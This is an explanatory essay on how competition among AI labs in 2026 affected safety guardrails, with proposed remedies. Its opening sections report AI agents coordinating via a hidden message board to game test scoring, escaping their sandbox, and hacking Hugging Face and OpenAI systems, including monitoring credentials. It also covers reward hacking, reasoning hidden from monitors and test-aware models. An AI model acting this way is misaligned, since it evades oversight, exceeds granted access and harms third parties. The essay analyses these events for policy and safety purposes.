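OpenAI had more than two months of warnings before it understood what its agents were doing in the summer of 2026. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
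| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents on an improvised message board | Nothing at the time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents going online without permission | Leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
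| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team fixed known weaknesses, and cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing; its reasoning monitors were not running on these tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation | Staff began stopping the tests, and traced the attack to OpenAI's agents |

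The final alert came 68 days after the first message and 22 days after staff decided on 27 June not to stop the test. By then, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

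Several guardrails failed together. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that was supposed to contain the agents, but the agents were capable enough to find weaknesses in it that nobody had known about. Chain-of-thought monitoring might have caught them, but OpenAI did not use it on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitors on the activities it thought were riskiest, which were internal use of its best models and their largest training runs.

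OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The people on call in June received a warning, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

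Training may have made the agents more likely to behave this way. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around them, and some received rewards for it. The company had also set tasks that may have had no solution, and it had not adequately taught the models to give up.

METR and Redwood Research carried out an outside investigation at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune (2026), they published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could get away with cheating.

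The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. But their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident, and almost all their data came from a single week in July. They therefore explain what the agents did much better than why people failed to stop them, and the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI to explain that failure.

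OpenAI does not blame competition in its account. The tests resumed after the outage before anyone understood the message board. The people who restarted them may have been in a hurry, or may not have known there was anything left to understand. The evidence of poor communication is stronger, because one team had seen the board in May and the leaders responding to the July outage did not know about it.

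### The report on Astra's hidden reasoning

A few days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that part of the model's design meant it would reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026) explains the technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*.

An ordinary reasoning model runs once through all the layers of its network to produce each piece of text, then uses that text as input for the next piece. A monitor can follow the model's steps by reading the text. A looped model runs the same group of layers several times before producing each piece of text, so more of its reasoning can happen without being written down. In some studies, looped models performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

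Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers objected that the report had caused undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki agreed that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in design. OpenAI's launch tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but the company has not shown how much of the difference, if any, came from the looped design.

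Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". No binding rule establishes this redline. The closest thing to one is a 2025 paper in which about 40 researchers, including Pachocki, asked developers to test how easily people could monitor their models and to publish the results. They also asked developers to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI published its results for Astra, including the unfavourable ones, and released the model anyway.

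Competition could well have encouraged the new design. Many business customers had been complaining about the cost of the best models, and a model that hides part of its reasoning is harder for rivals to copy through distillation. OpenAI has not given either as its reason. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about what other companies might do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

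Pachocki had a similar fear about the news coverage. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals believed that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning for better performance, they might do the same, even if OpenAI had not.

### A resignation and three dismissals

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Axios reported. His colleague Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon had seen the company from inside and gave up a job there, so his opinion deserves some weight. The statement Axios quotes is evidence that some insiders believe they are in a dangerous race, but it doesn't name a guardrail that Anthropic had lowered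 or skipped.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

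The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The guardrail at stake is the freedom of staff to raise concerns and work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report possible violations. If the three researchers are right, OpenAI has weakened that protection. But a company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, especially about models that can break into other organisations' systems. It is unclear from the public accounts what the three shared or whether they had permission. In the Associated Press's reporting, neither side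 names rivals as the cause.

### Guardrails that companies strengthened

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accepted delays that a company determined to stay ahead above all else would have avoided. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, nearly six weeks after it had traced the attack to its own agents. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced Astra's rating in September.

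The company also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use, including by customers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, though this varies a lot. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may stop legitimate tasks by mistake, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

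OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. If the people on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert in the most serious category is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let a test continue without understanding what the agents were doing. Under the new rule, that lack of understanding would be a reason to stop the test, at least if the alert were in the most serious category.

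OpenAI denied that these changes were only a reaction to the break-in. Its decision in August to pause some work on Astra supports that denial, because the company based the decision on its own tests of a model that had not been involved in the break-in. But the decision came less than three weeks after a very public failure, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as careful otherwise.

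Anthropic has also made some choices against its commercial interest. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from its models, though a lower figure would have been better for business. It let METR publish a critical review without removing anything. However, Anthropic has given up its promise to pause, and its new policy gives it more freedom to decide when to hold back a model.

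### How far competition explains the record

The table applies the same questions to each case. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Case | What happened to the guardrail | Did the company name rivals? | Likely role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI lowered it by replacing a fixed limit with a judgement | Partly, in the clause about careless rivals | Probably contributed |
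| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic lowered it by dropping its promise to pause | Yes, along with weak regulation | Important |
| Shorter tests and late reports | Companies lowered some standards and skipped others | No; OpenAI credited automation | Probably contributed |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents outgrew their containment, and staff misjudged warnings | No | Unknown |
| Astra's Critical rating | The model reached the threshold before OpenAI had updated its rules | No | Indirect, through the speed of progress |
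| Astra's less readable reasoning | The model partly outgrew monitoring, and its design may have added to this | No | Plausible, because of cost |
| OpenAI's dismissals | The two sides disagree | No | No evidence |

Anthropic's statement is the most direct evidence, because the company admitted that competition had affected a safety promise. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the effect of competition, since blaming rivals makes a choice look forced. They also have a reason to deny that they are rushing, so OpenAI's silence about rivals in the other cases is little evidence for or against competition having played a part.

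Companies may instead have loosened rules that were too strict. OpenAI, for example, now regards its earlier fear of GPT-2 as misplaced. Excess caution is also a fair explanation for taking persuasion off a list of catastrophic risks, but it explains Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause much less well. In the months after that decision, Anthropic raised its own risk rating and disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, which are both reasons to be less sure that the old rule was too cautious.

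Poor management explains much of the Hugging Face incident, including why the May sighting did not reach the right people and why staff dismissed the alert. But Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Bad luck or a few poor decisions at one company cannot fully explain such similar failures at three competitors. All three may have been in too much of a hurry to secure their tests properly. They may also have underestimated what the new models could do, which could have happened without a race.

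In many of the cases, models became too capable for fixed rules. A company with no rivals would eventually face the same problem, but it could wait to release a Critical model until it had finished writing the rules for one. OpenAI had expected to write those rules first but ran out of time. Competition probably made models improve faster, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no comparable AI industry without competition.

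The formal models predict that competition puts the most pressure on guardrails that cause delays, and the record mostly fits. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and OpenAI shortened tests that once took months, while both companies strengthened measures that don't have to delay a release, such as monitoring and published reports. The fit is far from perfect, because OpenAI's training pause also took time, and any company would like cheaper tests even without rivals.

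So far, there is good evidence that competition helped weaken some written promises, and weaker evidence that it shortened tests. There is no good evidence that it caused the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious guardrail failure at any of these companies. Internal records, such as messages showing who asked for more time to test a model and what their managers replied, could settle more of these questions, but very few are public.

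## What could keep guardrails in place during a race

Anthropic's promise to pause applied only to itself, and the company dropped it while its rivals kept racing. To prevent this, a remedy has to reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, usually by making rivals be careful too. Other guardrails weaken because a company can skip them without outsiders finding out, or because models improve faster than anyone can repair the guardrails. Few of the remedies people proposed in 2026 address all three causes.

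### The call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It also said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and senior staff at Google and Meta.

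They wanted the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier", so that a slowdown would be possible if needed, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

In September Pachocki went further and called for voluntary slowdowns. He argued that OpenAI could not do this alone, and that holding companies to formal safety standards would require international coordination. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

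A week later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed Amodei because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

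Amodei had seen little point in a pause when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He was not proposing to halt training, and he set out three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
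- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the proposal, but in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White reports a specific promise only from Altman, who said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed independent evaluators but said companies also needed to speed up and spread the benefits of AI. So the leaders agreed much more clearly about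 independent evaluation than about speed.

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none of them would fall behind by testing a model for longer, which could reduce the pressure to lower guardrails. Researchers would also have more time to repair guardrails before the next model arrived, so models could be less likely to outgrow them. But this works only if companies spend the extra time on safety and every serious competitor slows down too.

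A call for pacing does not by itself slow anyone down. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with Amodei's view that companies have to slow down together, but it also means Anthropic had not yet shown what slowing down would look like.

### Incumbents and enforcement

Critics object that the companies asking for a slowdown are the ones already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The Chinese commentary in Huxiu makes a similar complaint about countries, arguing that one that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that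 international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards would turn the leaders' position into law.

Whether this is right depends on what the rule limits. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until researchers develop better monitoring. The leader reaches the limit and waits while the follower catches up. A rule that limits how fast each company may improve would instead keep them the same distance apart. Expensive audits would also favour incumbents, since a large company can pay for them more easily than a new one. Amodei's wording gives his critics some support, because he says coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

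Amodei's view of who should decide has also developed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Elected governments would then set the rules instead of companies, though companies could still lobby over them.

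Enforcement is the harder problem. According to White, China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. Going by Raschka's measurements, if American companies stopped at a limit and Chinese companies continued at their present pace, the best Chinese open-weight model would match the best public American model in about three months. Catching up might take longer if Chinese companies learn from American releases, because there would be fewer releases to learn from. Unless China also agrees to slow down, American companies that insist on staying ahead therefore have only a few months of lead to use for safety work.

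Competition law also makes pacing difficult within the United States, because rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges some joint research and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He thinks regulators can distinguish an agreement on safety or the pace of research from one on prices, but he does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

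### How to measure the frontier

A limit on capability needs a measure that every company can use and none can easily manipulate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

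loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a 41% chance has a loss of about 0.9, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki expected models with a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test to have important new abilities that nobody could yet specify. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits" and not to cross the first until they reached a definite milestone in understanding or monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

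There may not be long to agree on guardrails. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate, but less than eight months at the later rate.

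But companies' figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 9. If one splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.69. The second would seem to have reached Pachocki's window, though it is no better at prediction. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but companies would also need to use the same test text.

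Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He thought loss was useful for research but had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can change the number by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. A limit on pre-training could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The table gives some of the summary's figures, with capability measured by an index that Anthropic uses.

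| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

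Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a company could cheat on a limit on how low a model's perplexity may go. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If somebody then lifted or broke the limit, a company could use all of those methods at once and make up most of the lost time.

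Even so, Larsen and his co-authors would support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged whether companies were keeping to it. The limit would give people some more time, and companies could improve the standard later. This seems right as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient, since Larsen and his co-authors also think a company may be able to build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pre-trained models through later training alone.

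Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Using several measures makes it harder to cheat by improving one number. But the measures can support different conclusions, and then somebody has to decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to automating research are also getting harder to measure.

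### Outside checks and who controls them

Most of these measurements come from inside the companies, so outsiders have to trust the companies or check for themselves. Embedded evaluators could catch a company that skips a test or secretly builds a stronger model. This would also shorten the lag that makes pacing agreements fragile. But under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would verify and report without the power to stop a release.

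Competition can limit what outside assessors tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the basis for AP's report of a twofold speed-up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for secrecy during a race, but it prevents other experts from checking METR's reasoning. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

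A company can also refuse a voluntary inspection. White reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing while Amodei was calling for closer outside scrutiny.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Gan describes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

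1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the company.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Their deadline for minimum standards for internal controls is 31 January 2027. These dates make the promises easier to check, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have broken its promise.

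The accord mainly addresses skipped guardrails. If managers ignore a safety team's objection to a release, an auditor and a board committee now have a chance to notice. But the accord sets no penalties, and companies do not have to publish the audit results. Each company also hires its own auditor, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

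### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

A fine changes the incentives in a race only if it is large enough and likely enough. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum is €1.8 billion. If the company expects to earn an extra €2 billion by skipping two months of tests, and thinks there is a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is €0.9 billion. Losing access to European customers could cost it much more, so the Commission's power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent. But developers do not need its approval before a release,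 and a model may already have done harm by the time the Commission acts. The Commission also cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

The 2026 break-ins may soon test how far these powers reach. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can regulate a model once it is on the market but has much less power over the internal tests in which the year's worst incidents occurred.

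### Testing modelled on aviation

In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. Amodei thought stricter rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and poorly targeted rules could have imposed burdens without addressing the real risks. By 2026, he considered the dangers clear enough to regulate.

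Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tester could be a public agency or a private evaluator that the government licensed and inspected. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, but only on those grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

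A law requiring every developer to pass the same tests would remove more of the competitive pressure than the accord does, because a careful company would no longer lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. It would work much like the safety standards that stayed in force after the United States deregulated air fares.

It has weaknesses too. AI evaluators can't rely on well-tested engineering as aircraft inspectors can, and the models they evaluate may recognise when they are being tested. The threshold could also miss important models if developers find ways to train more capable ones with the same computing power. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but also more harmless ones. A power to block release does not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, unless the law treats internal use as a release or regulates it separately.

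### Audits without a limit on speed

Gan concluded from his model of three competing labs that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab could still improve its chance of winning by speeding up. An audit might make a lab put more resources into safety, and Gan represents this by raising the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety. The table compares this with other policies, using his assumption that an unrestrained race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

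| Policy | Share of computing power that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint, with 5% spent on safety | 50% | 75% |
| Every lab has to spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab cuts its research share to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule limits every lab to 0.06% | None are racing | 6% |

Raising safety spending fivefold helps considerably, but the labs partly offset the gain by diverting computing power from customers to race faster. If a common rule also governed their research, the same safety spending would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

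One lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of what the common rule does. The other two labs slow down somewhat, though they still account for most of the danger. But when one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common pace would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

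In Gan's model, labs choose one pace and stick to it, so they cannot slow down on condition that their rivals do the same. Restraint sometimes lasts without a binding rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can make their pace depend on what their rivals do. Gan also does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. A strict auditor might stop a dangerous test or find a flaw that extra spending would have missed. His conclusion about audits would also change if an auditor could hold back an AI model until it passed, because the audit would then limit speed.

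The other way to remove the contest in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately, though even a short delay would give a lab a head start. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how far real companies are from publishing everything immediately.

A common rule on research would be hard to enforce, because a lab that secretly exceeded its share would gain an advantage over labs that obeyed. Anthropic's proposal to publish how it divides its computing power would help inspectors enforce the rule, if they could confirm the figures. Larsen and his co-authors point out that a company could switch its computers back to capability research as soon as a limit ended, so regulators would have to lift the limit gradually.

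### How a safety case works without full understanding

A regulator could set conditions for each release instead of slowing the whole industry. It could require the developer to present a safety case and let outsiders try to find flaws in it. In the post that proposed common limits, Pachocki said developers should agree on how to challenge each other's safety cases by the time people first use a new model, which would include use inside the company.

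A safety case starts with a definite claim and breaks it into smaller claims that people can test. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent pay its invoices. It claims that the agent will make a forbidden payment in fewer than one in 50,000 tasks, and supports this with two pieces of evidence:

- The agent completes 3,000 realistic test tasks without attempting a forbidden payment, so it probably attempts one in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks.
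- A simple, separate program blocks all of the 300 forbidden payments that testers send it, so it probably lets through fewer than one in 100.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden payment goes through in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Each bound has 95% confidence, so there is at most a 10% chance that one or both are wrong. People have to understand the program that blocks payments, which might be only a page of ordinary code, but they don't have to explain how the agent makes decisions. A safety case like this one puts the most important protection in something people can understand.

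Reviewers can also use the argument to see where to look for mistakes. If the agent recognised the test tasks, the first bound could be worthless. If it learned to probe the payment system and act only when the block had failed, its failures would no longer be independent of the block's, and the company could claim only that forbidden payments happen in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. The calculation covers only forbidden payments, so it would miss an agent that leaked the company's bank details.

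Competition can weaken a safety case if the developer decides what counts as enough evidence. Larsen and his co-authors consider a promise to write a "viable safety case" easier to game than a limit on loss, because a limit at least has a definite number. If an independent regulator set the acceptable level of risk in advance, it would be harder to lower the standard just before a launch. In a scenario Gan uses to calibrate his model, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Those numbers are the scenario writers' judgements, but even optimistic supporters of safety cases evidently do not expect safety cases to remove most of the danger in an unrestrained race.

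### Utah's AI prescriptions

A regulator can also let a system's record decide how much freedom it gets. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) described its stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

| Prescriptions | What a physician does |
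|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves each one before the patient receives it |
| From there up to the 500th | Reviews the decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500, the bound falls to about 0.6%. An error that happens once in 1,000 prescriptions would still have only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500:

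1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

That would be a poor standard for a drug that could kill someone. It is more reasonable for acne creams, because the worst likely outcome is fairly mild and a patient with a bad reaction can stop using the cream. The weekly sample can then show, though slowly, whether the AI's performance changes. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contained an error, they would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one error in a given week.

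The pilot works without an explanation of the AI's reasoning because a physician can look at a patient's skin and history and judge whether the prescription was sensible. But a general-purpose model does thousands of kinds of work, and 500 good acne prescriptions are no evidence that it can safely manage a hospital's computers. Some of its work also can't be checked quickly. An expert might need weeks to find a subtle flaw in a large program, and the model could write hundreds more programs in that time.

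Scale is also a problem, because a popular model could complete its first 500 tasks within a second of launch, before anyone had reviewed one. A single failure in a cyberattack or a biology experiment might be intolerable. A model that can recognise tests might also behave well while physicians approved every prescription, then behave differently once they checked only a sample.

Regulators could still expand a general model's permissions in stages for each kind of work. A hospital might let an agent draft changes to its computer systems, then make small changes that staff can reverse, and only later make larger ones. The hospital would have to start again for a different task or a substantially retrained model, which would be slow and expensive. Competition tempts companies to shorten this kind of delay. Utah's schedule resists that pressure in one respect, because it loosens oversight after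 a set number of cases, not on a set date. If a regulator required the same number of reviewed cases from every company, a developer could move faster only by collecting the evidence sooner.
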